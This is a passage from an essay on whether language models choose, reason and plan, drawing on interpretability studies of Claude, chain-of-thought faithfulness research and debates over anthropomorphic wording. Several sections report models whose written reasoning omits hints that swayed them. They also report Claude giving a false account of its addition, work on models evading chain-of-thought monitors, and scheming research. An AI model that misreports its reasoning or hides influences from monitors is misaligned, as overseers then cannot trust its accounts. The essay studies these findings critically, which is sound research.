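The two findings are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes consistently when it has to pick between two and rank them differently when it has to rate each one out of ten. Forcing a choice may create some of this consistency. A model that is almost indifferent between two outcomes still has to name one, and if a slight bias always tips it the same way, its answers will look like a consistent preference. Adding a "no preference" option would help to distinguish near-indifference from preference. Averaging over both orders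 of presentation makes a model that always names the first outcome come out as indifferent, but it does not remove biases caused by the wording.

People's answers also depend on how a question is asked, and nobody concludes from this that people never choose. But the format effects do rule out the simplest picture, in which a model always answers from one fixed list of values. On present evidence, the wording of a question helps produce the preference as well as reveal it.

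### Who would be doing the choosing?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest that a chatbot's replies come from a character the model plays. The same network can write the lines of a helpful assistant, a pirate or a rude shopkeeper, depending on the text so far. So when Claude declines to answer a question, it might be the network or the character that chooses.

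Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to play thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. Suppose a model agrees to play, answers ten questions, and reveals that the object was a toaster. If the user regenerates that last reply, the object may be a kettle, which fits the ten answers just as well. The character claimed to have picked an object at the beginning, but if the network had settled on the toaster then, regenerating only the last reply shouldn't change the object. Shanahan and colleagues describe the network as keeping many possible versions of the character open and narrowing them down as the conversation proceeds.

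That example predates models with long chains of thought. A current model could write "toaster" in its reasoning before the first question, and if it could still read that text later, every regenerated ending would reveal the same object. The character would then have an object in mind in the sense that the system had recorded one.

A language model can be compared to an actor. Macbeth decides to kill the king, but the actor playing him doesn't. An improvising actor does choose what her character will do, and she has purposes of her own, such as getting a laugh. Shanahan and colleagues doubt that a language model has anything corresponding to the actor's own purposes. List would attribute free will to the whole system that makes the choices rather than to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute it to a person rather than to her brain. That rules out the hardware as the thing that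 chooses, but it could still be either the network or the character.

The distinction matters less for a character that developers have trained into the network. Claude's habit of declining questions about strangers recurs across conversations and depends on features that researchers can locate and switch off, so "Claude declined" and "the network produced a refusal" describe the same mechanism. The two descriptions stop being equivalent when the role changes. If a user asked for a short story about Michael Batkin, Claude would presumably make him a chess player, or anything else, rather than decline.

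Whether a model's replies are inconsistent also depends on the role it is playing. Keshet describes a model that writes in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another defends breaking them, and takes this as a sign that it is committed to neither view. The criticism is fair if the same assistant gave both replies in earnest, but the network may have been portraying two characters with settled and opposite views. To show that Claude has a preference, researchers would need to find it across the many conversations in which the network is portraying Claude. If the preference disappeared when a user asked the network to play a pirate, that wouldn't be evidence against it.

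## Do models reason between question and answer?

A model that reasons reaches its answer through steps that support it, so Claude isn't reasoning when it declines a question just because a name is unfamiliar. Researchers have looked for such steps in both the activations and the chain of thought. They disagree about whether to call what they found reasoning, partly because philosophers disagree about what reasoning is in people.

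### Two accounts of reasoning

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, describe someone looking for her keys. She thinks they are in her bag or her jacket, and that they aren't in her jacket, so she comes to think they are in her bag. On a modest account, this is reasoning because the first two thoughts lead her to the third, which must be true if the first two are. Many good inferences are weaker. Fingerprints on a weapon, for example, support a conclusion about who used it but don't guarantee it.

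One thought can also cause another without any reasoning. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a person who comes to associate Donald Trump's presidency with the eventual explosion of the sun after a psychology experiment. Good arguments won't break that association, which weakens only if she repeatedly has one thought without the other. An inference, by contrast, responds to evidence. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that she has been the victim of a prank, stops inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

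In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Boghossian (2012) sets a stricter standard, which he calls the Taking Condition. The person with the keys must take her premises to support her conclusion, and draw the conclusion *because* she takes them to support it. The condition is meant to explain why reasoning seems to be something a person does and not just something that happens to her.

The condition risks a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895 in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing a further premise:

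1. The keys are in the bag or the jacket.
2. They aren't in the jacket.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, the keys are in the bag.

The condition now applies to all three premises. To draw the conclusion, she has to believe a fourth, "If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the keys are in the bag". She then needs a fifth, and so on without end, so she never looks in the bag.

One reply is that the link between premises and conclusion is a rule the reasoner follows, not another premise. McHugh and Way answer that accepting a general rule isn't the same as taking these premises to support this conclusion, and that getting from one to the other seems to need a further inference. They add that children and animals seem to reason without having the concept of a reason. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the taking condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we think we get by inference.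 In later work, Boghossian himself describes quick, effortless inferences in which the conclusion seems to come automatically, with no apparent state of taking the premises to support it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the rule is built into the system, which does not need to represent it to follow it. They cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process, although an association would normally work in both directions.

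On the modest account, a network reasons if it represents an intermediate step and moves from it to the answer in a way that preserves or supports truth. On Boghossian's account, the network must also represent the step as supporting the answer, and that representation must help cause the answer. A network could meet the modest account without meeting Boghossian's because, as McHugh and Way note, treating something as support doesn't require representing it as support. But they also take inference to be something a whole person does, not the information processing inside her. A skeptic can therefore accept that a network contains intermediate steps and still deny that the model infers anything.

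### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The Dallas experiment from the first section is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku takes an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues also tested the parts of that computation separately. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and Claude then gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features left "Texas" almost unchanged but weakened a group of features that lead Claude to name a capital. When the team suppressed that group directly, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

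So one part of the computation identifies the state, and another determines what to say about it. Swapping "Texas" for "California" produced "Sacramento" because the second part works on whichever state it receives. It works less well on some places that aren't US states, whose features the team had to add more strongly to change the answer.

Claude also has a shortcut, in which some of the influence on "Austin" comes directly from "Dallas" without passing through "Texas", much as one familiar name might remind someone of another. The two routes operate at the same time and favour the same answer, so Claude both reasons and remembers, as a Texan who heard the question probably would.

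On the longer route, Claude retrieves the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Even if this is only two memories in a row, neither fact alone answers the question and together they guarantee the answer, which is enough for the modest account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would want more, because they think an inference follows a logical rule that works whatever the thoughts are about. Researchers could test for this by telling Claude that Dallas has become part of Florida. If "Florida" features replaced the "Texas" ones and Claude answered "Tallahassee", it would have changed the intermediate step in response to a reason rather than because someone had altered its activations.

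### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model adds 36 and 59 without writing any working. One path works with approximate sizes and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another works with the last digits and uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths determine the answer only in combination. If the first path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only possibility ending in 5.

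When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method people learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever computation gave correct answers, so nothing ensured that its explanation would match its computation.

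The false explanation doesn't show that Claude failed to reason, because people often misdescribe processes that did take place in them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported that shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but denied that its position had affected them. The mistake matters more on Boghossian's account, because the obvious way to find out what someone takes to support a conclusion is to ask them. Claude cited a carried 1 that played no part in the computation, so its explanation is no evidence that it grasped why its actual steps led to 95.

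The steps are surprisingly general. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also became active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The citation contained no explicit addition problem, so the model had to identify the sum as well as calculate it.

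The model can also use an intermediate result without writing it. Given (4 + 5) × 3, features for the sum push the model towards writing "9", but other features, which detect that the expression continues, help it use the nine to reach 27. This looks more like reasoning than adding 36 and 59 does, because the model uses one result to get another.

### Unspoken words in newer models

A skeptic could still compare these steps to the processing in someone's visual system, which helps her find her jacket but is not one of her thoughts. People can use some information in speech and deliberate thought, but most of their processing is not available for either. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried to draw a similar line inside Claude. They looked for activation patterns that Claude could put into words, then examined what else it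 used them for.

Their technique, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern for each token in the vocabulary. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones:

J = average of (change at the final layer) / (change at the earlier layer)

J is a table that gives the effect of each number in one list of changes on each number in the other, averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a set of activations by J, and then applying the fixed multiplication that normally produces the model's output, gives a score for each token. A pattern might lead to a certain word in only one text, so averaging helps the lens pick out patterns that generally make the model more likely to produce the word, now or later.

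For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken step, this kind of replacement produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

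Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect at earlier layers than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. A simpler explanation is that the pattern for "spider" contains a little of the pattern for "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly, but then both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the leading number at later and later layers of Opus 4.5.

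The same pattern can also serve several purposes. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The researchers can't tell whether Claude handles small numbers in some other way or the lens is bad at finding them.

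The lens also revealed planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude ended the couplet with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" at every position in the text, the ending became "morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the word before it. This is backward planning in a newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote the carrot couplet.

The experiment most relevant to the skeptic used passages in Spanish. The researchers swapped Claude's pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude evidently had information about the language in more than one form, and it used the reportable form to answer questions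 but not to continue the passage.

The researchers then suppressed the ten most active patterns of this kind at each position, except those for words Claude was about to write. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also coped much better with mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the text stored results it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

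These results weaken the comparison with the visual system, because in many of these cases the model could report the intermediate step and use it for other tasks. Hugging Face's *J-Space* applies the technique to an open model, so outsiders can try it. The lens only covers concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its developers consider it approximate. It also doesn't test Boghossian's condition, because a model can represent "spider" and then "8" without representing that the first is a reason for the second.

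### Does the chain of thought show how the model got its answer?

The steps a model writes out may or may not be the ones it used to reach its answer, and Anthropic gives examples of both from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote out the steps, and features for the square root of 64 were active inside it. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

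In a third case, the user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and suggested that the answer was 4, when it is actually 3. Internally, Claude worked backwards from the 4 to a cosine of 0.8, since 5 × 0.8 = 4, but its written steps started with the cosine and ended with the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) had already found this kind of mismatch by studying only the models' behaviour, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now several generations old, and their developers hadn't trained them to produce the long chains of thought that later became common.

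In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models with that training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Rewarding a model for correct answers made it acknowledge hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

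These experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer, but not that the steps it does contain have no effect. A juror might lean towards a guilty verdict because she dislikes the defendant, then work through the evidence and convict him based on it. Her account would omit the dislike, but the evidence might still have been essential to her decision. To find out whether written steps matter, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

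In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then had the model carry on from there. The final answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. The rarely changed answers fit the finding in the previous section that some decisions are readable before the written reasoning starts.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) later replied, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, that hints are a poor test because they are so easy to use. They distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that helps to compute it. A model can adopt a hinted answer in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the steps that matter have to appear in the text in some form.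 Xu and colleagues' digit-counting task is a simple example. The 25% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it needs pages of working to solve a problem.

### Are the written steps reasoning at all?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) object to calling the text before a model's answer "reasoning" or "thinking", and prefer "intermediate tokens". The text resembles human reasoning because developers trained models on similar text. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this resemblance is not evidence that the text does for the model what reasoning does for a person. The resemblance can also make users trust wrong answers.

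Their best evidence comes from small transformers that members of the same group trained from scratch to find routes through mazes. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues gave the models training examples that each included a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze. A program could check these records step by step, which is impossible with ordinary prose. The trained models often produced an invalid record and then a correct route. The researchers also trained a model on examples that paired each maze with the record from a different maze. It found routes about as well as the model trained on the correct records, and it did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

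Intermediate text can help even when it has no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model to check whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The model could solve hard versions of the problem if it first wrote a row of dots, but not if it had to answer immediately. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so the useful computation happened in the activations. However, the model only learned to use the dots after special training.

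These experiments show that intermediate text doesn't have to be meaningful to help, but the text Claude or ChatGPT writes may still be meaningful. The maze models never learned a natural language, and the content of the mismatched records was useless to the model trained on them. Claude and ChatGPT have learned from billions of valid arguments, so the content of their intermediate text may be useful to them.

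Invalid steps are also weaker evidence against reasoning than they seem. According to McHugh and Way, someone who reaches a true conclusion by an invalid inference has still reasoned, but badly. When a model writes invalid steps and then a correct route, it may have reasoned badly from those steps and been lucky, or the route may not have depended on what the steps say.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's answer depends on the content of its chain of thought. They replaced single sentences in the chain with sentences that had a different meaning, let the model continue many times, and measured how much its final answers changed. Most sentences made little difference. The most influential ones tended to set out a plan or go back to check an earlier step. The content of those sentences affected the answer, which is hard to reconcile with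 the idea that the chain of thought works only as filler.

Kambhampati and colleagues are right that we shouldn't assume a chain of thought is reasoning just because it reads like reasoning, but we also shouldn't assume that it isn't. On the functional reading, a written step is part of the model's reasoning if it supports the next step and the model would have continued differently without it. Some sentences in a chain of thought meet this standard, but many don't.

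### Does failure show that a model doesn't reason?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a paper that many readers took as proof that models only appear to reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models with long chains of thought four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has

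2ⁿ − 1 moves

which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models did well on small towers, but their accuracy collapsed to almost nothing at around ten discs. As the puzzles approached this point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped.

Lawsen (2025) criticised the design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named a Claude model as co-author. The models had to write out every move, so solutions for the largest towers exceeded the permitted answer length. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three had no solution, but the models still lost marks for failing to solve them.

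The second criticism is decisive for those puzzles, but the first explains less. If each move takes about 10 tokens, fifteen discs require over 300,000 tokens, well over the 64,000 limit. But ten discs require only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve it a few moves at a time.

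Long solutions also magnify small errors. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the solution, its chance of completing ten discs is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has about a 0.003% chance of finishing a 1,023-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. The number of solved puzzles can therefore collapse suddenly even when the model gets almost every move right. Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves if they couldn't write anything down. These errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. That is a real weakness, but giving up on a long task is different from being unable to reason about it.

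Some patterns of failure are evidence that a model does not reason. For example, a model that solves familiar problems but fails on new ones with the same structure is probably relying on memory. The disguised block-stacking problems were a good test for this pattern, and early models did very badly on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* finds similar limits in how robustly models reason and how well they transfer what they know to new problems, and concludes that the case for *human-like* reasoning is insufficient. Models could still reason in a narrower or less reliable way, and a model could reason about some problems and fall back on familiar patterns in others.

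Results in mathematics have since made it harder to argue that models have a general inability to reason. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, and later models have scored far higher. AI systems have also written proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

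A proof that passes such a check meets the demand for truth-preserving steps as strictly as any human argument does. A system that reliably produces new proofs of this kind therefore seems to reason on the modest account, although the reasoning may be done by the whole process of drafting, checking and revising rather than by any single forward pass. The check doesn't show whether the model meets Boghossian's condition, because Lean confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, and a proof could pass even if the model had no grasp of why they do.

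## How does human vocabulary affect interpretability research?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A programmer who called his program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" would soon tell people that the program understood its input, though he had only named the loop after what he hoped it would do. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remedy, which was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short commentary on McDermott's paper of the same name, notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed.

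Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, in reply to the usual defence that experts know the words are shorthand. Some of her examples are more wishful than others. When an IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, the verb suggested comprehension that nobody had demonstrated. When AlphaGo's lead researcher said that the program only "thought it would win" towards the end of a match, he was at least describing something inside it, because AlphaGo computed an estimate of its chance of winning.

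Interpretability researchers find a pattern in a model and name it after looking at evidence. Programmers didn't write the part of Claude that responds to rabbits, so they couldn't name it in advance for what they wanted it to do. That makes "rabbit" a better kind of name than "UNDERSTAND", but it can still take on extra meaning when the research reaches the public.

### From a pattern of numbers to "Claude plans"

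Researchers label a feature, such as "rabbit" in the carrot couplet, by reading the passages on which it is most active. Suppose the feature is active on 10,000 passages, and a researcher reads the top 20, all of which mention rabbits. She has read only the 0.2% of passages with the strongest activation, and the other 9,980 might mention hares, hutches or magicians' hats.

The label is a guess about what the passages have in common. Other guesses, such as "small furry animals", would usually fit the same 20 passages, and the choice affects what counts as a successful intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues added their "rabbit" feature, one of the resulting lines ended in "a timid hare". This counts as a success if the label refers to a kind of animal, but not if it refers to the word "rabbit".

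The team then grouped features with similar labels and treated each group as a unit. This makes a trace readable, but it assumes the features in a group have the same effect. If five features share the label "rabbit" and only one affects the word "like", a reader can't tell this from the group's name.

The researchers draw the groups as boxes joined by arrows. Their diagram omits weak connections and doesn't explain the part of the computation that their substitute network fails to reproduce. The result is easy to read as a story in which the sound of the rhyme leads to "rabbit" and "rabbit" leads to "like". The word "planned" first appears at about this stage. It describes what the features do in the poem, which can't be established by reading the passages that activate them. The evidence for it comes from the interventions at the line break.

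Anthropic's public summary made Claude the subject of its sentences about planning. It put "thinking" in quotation marks when it said that Claude began thinking of words that rhyme with "grab it", but it didn't do the same for "plans" when it said that Claude wrote the line "with these plans in mind". The most quoted sentence says that Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead, without mentioning features or poems. But the team had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated, and it hadn't tested letters or essays.

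According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an active verb also encourages readers to treat its subject as an agent that acts intentionally. For example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the same grammatical form as a sentence about what a geography teacher says.

### Labels that fit too easily

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how much a label can depend on the texts researchers use. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one dataset but could have a different, equally obvious theme in another. Similarly, a feature that looked like "rabbit" in children's stories might look like "laboratory animals" in medical papers. Researchers now usually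 label features instead of neurons, hoping that each will have a single meaning, but they still tend to start from the top examples.

A label can also correctly predict when a feature is active without showing anything about what the network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues looked for features in untrained networks with random parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into patterns that are each active on only a few texts. A language model labeled each pattern, and an automatic test measured how well the label predicted where the pattern would be active. In many cases, the untrained networks scored about as well as trained ones.

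Even a random, untrained network turns the tokens for "rabbit" and "table" into different numbers, so a tool that looks for patterns can find one that goes with rabbits. A list of sensible-looking features is therefore poor evidence that a model uses those concepts. The result doesn't undermine the interventions on Claude, because an untrained network can't write a couplet.

More than one explanation may also fit a whole computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions and searched them for every possible explanation. One function was "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. Méloux and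 colleagues found many circuits in the same network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several incompatible interpretations.

Nobody can search a network the size of Claude in this way. Researchers normally stop at the first explanation that works, and the concepts they start with influence which one that is. A team looking for plans and a team looking for word associations could each find a circuit that passed its own tests. Deciding between them would require an intervention for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

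### Safeguards

Some of these mistakes are easier to avoid if researchers settle on their labels before they intervene, because almost any result will fit a label that can be adjusted afterwards. One person could read the texts and write down "rabbits and similar animals", and another could run the experiment and count the lines that end in such an animal. The "timid hare" would then count as a success under a rule written in advance.

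Comparing an effect with a random baseline shows how impressive it is. In Bush and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, even random patterns sometimes changed the network's route, so the real patterns had less effect than their success rate alone suggests. Researchers could also run their whole procedure on an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did, to see how many convincing labels it produces.

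Making a prediction that could fail also helps. If the "rabbit" features at the line break only reflect the topic of carrots, they should be just as active after "He saw a carrot in the ground", which doesn't rhyme with "rabbit". If they represent a candidate rhyme, they should be much weaker there, and features for words such as "found" should be active instead. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features partly to the sound of "grab it", which supports the rhyme explanation, but a comparison across many pairs of lines would be a stronger test.

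These precautions do more to make the results reliable than to justify the word "plan". A team could define a plan in advance as any feature that changes the end of a line, add random baselines, and confirm its prediction in every poem. Critics could accept all of the results and still say the definition was too weak.

### Do the words limit what researchers study?

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers describe their systems in human terms. They adapted a method called AnthroScore, which hides the name of a system in a sentence and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fill the gap. The score is

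A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

For "The model plans its rhyme", the probabilities might be 6% for "he", 3% for "she" and 3% for "it", which gives a score of log 3, or about 1.1. For "The model has 14 billion parameters", "he" and "she" might total 1% and "it" 50%, which gives about −3.9. A positive score means a human pronoun fits better than "it". Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences had a positive score.

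Among nearly 159,000 computer science abstracts, the share that counted as anthropomorphic rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mentioned large language models, it reached 48%. In an older collection of computational linguistics papers, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems were among the topics with the highest rates, while syntax and semantics were among those with the lowest.

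The figures measure how often researchers write sentences that would suit a person, but not how often those sentences are wrong. Interpretability researchers often ask whether a model knows or plans something, and a paper that concluded it doesn't could score as highly as one that concluded it does.

Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the words. They identify five that they think restrict research.

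| Area | Assumption | How it has helped | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best for models | Chains of thought | Reasoning in activations instead of words |
| Alignment, or making models safe and helpful | Models should reason about human values | Training on people's preferences | Detailed rules for each role a model has |
| Evaluation | Tests should measure models as they measure people | Use of existing exams | Tests designed around the weaknesses of next-token prediction |
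| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgements or intentions | Names for problems, such as "deception" | Treating the output as role play |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat interfaces | More structured forms of input |

The assumption about explaining behaviour most obviously affects interpretability. A researcher who calls a false answer a deception will look for an intention to deceive, and may neglect the training data that made the answer likely. The assumption about training can also affect the design of tools. The Jacobian lens detects concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss anything that people have no word for. Researchers can still find such concepts by other methods. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found a feature for sums near 92, a concept with no everyday name.

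Ibrahim and Cheng don't want researchers to give up human comparisons, which they credit with several advances. They support the alternatives with promising examples rather than a comparison of teams that used human terms with teams that avoided them, so it's hard to tell how much the vocabulary has hindered the field. Chains of thought, one of the human-like methods they question, are now standard in leading models.

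### Do the words mislead readers?

Experiments have given limited support to the assumption, common among critics, that human terms make the public trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of products and described each product twice, once in human terms and once without them. In every pair, their 954 participants saw one description of each kind and chose which product they would trust more. When asked about their own use, they chose the product described in human terms 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that could easily be chance.

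The type of product may matter more than the verb used to describe it. Words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", looked like an exception in the first of two studies, where participants chose products described with them 56.5% of the time. The figure fell to 49.8% in the second study, which used the same kind of wording for different products. Participants still tended to prefer the original products when they were described in human terms, even though those descriptions now used another kind of human wording.

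*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used wording much closer to that of interpretability research. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. One version of the articles said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". In 718 responses, the wording had little or no effect on opinions about matters such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, or whether people might lose control of it. A separate group did change their views after reading articles about the dangers of AI, so the method could detect a change.

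Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure might still have an effect. Their participants lived in the United States in 2026 and had probably come across such language many times, so reading a few more pages of it may have had little effect.

Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 people a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video. People who saw the companion video believed more strongly that models had capacities such as intentions and memory, and a second study with 604 people gave the same result. But presenting a model as a companion is a much bigger change than writing that Claude "plans" a rhyme, which doesn't suggest that Claude is a companion.

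The risk may also depend on which human qualities people attribute to a model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while people who attributed more feelings to it were slightly less likely to. "Plan" and "reason" describe intelligence, so if these words affect reliance at all, they might increase it, but the study found only a correlation. The overview lists 21 concerns about anthropomorphism, in five groups that cover knowledge, emotions, human agency, moral questions and institutions, but doesn't estimate how common or serious the possible harms are.

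None of these experiments tested the people McDermott was most worried about, the researchers themselves. Someone could show two groups of interpretability researchers the same diagram, with a box labelled "planned word: rabbit" for the first group and "feature 4127" for the second, and ask them to predict the results of several interventions. The human label would be misleading the first group if they predicted worse than the second, and helping them if they predicted better.

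### The apes that seemed to talk

In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes to use language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught 132 signs to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan. Many people took this as a new phrase, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. When he reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

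*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that research on AI "scheming" is repeating these mistakes. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper finds that this research relies too much on striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and has unclear theories and exaggerated language. In one study, for example, models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test, and the researchers described this as models knowing when they are being tested. But recognising a test in a transcript is different from realising that one is taking a test.

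They also think alarming stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then to shut down, it may sometimes follow one instruction and sometimes the other. Nobody would be frightened if a model told to recommend one dessert gave similarly inconsistent answers after learning that another was better.

The couplet experiments do better than ape-language research on several of these points. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear alternative to planning, that Claude improvised, and they could test it by changing Claude's activations. Terrace had no such access to Nim. But the team added "green" to Claude's activations and then counted how often that word appeared in the output, which resembles the trainers' prompting.

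One objection to Summerfield and colleagues is that a single case is enough to show that something dangerous can happen. They answer that one case may be an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may have made a mistake, and we would need to see a pattern before accusing him of cheating. They concede that the comparison with apes is imperfect, because AI systems improve quickly and a study with every possible control might appear too late to be useful. They also accept that mental terms sometimes reasonably describe what a model does.

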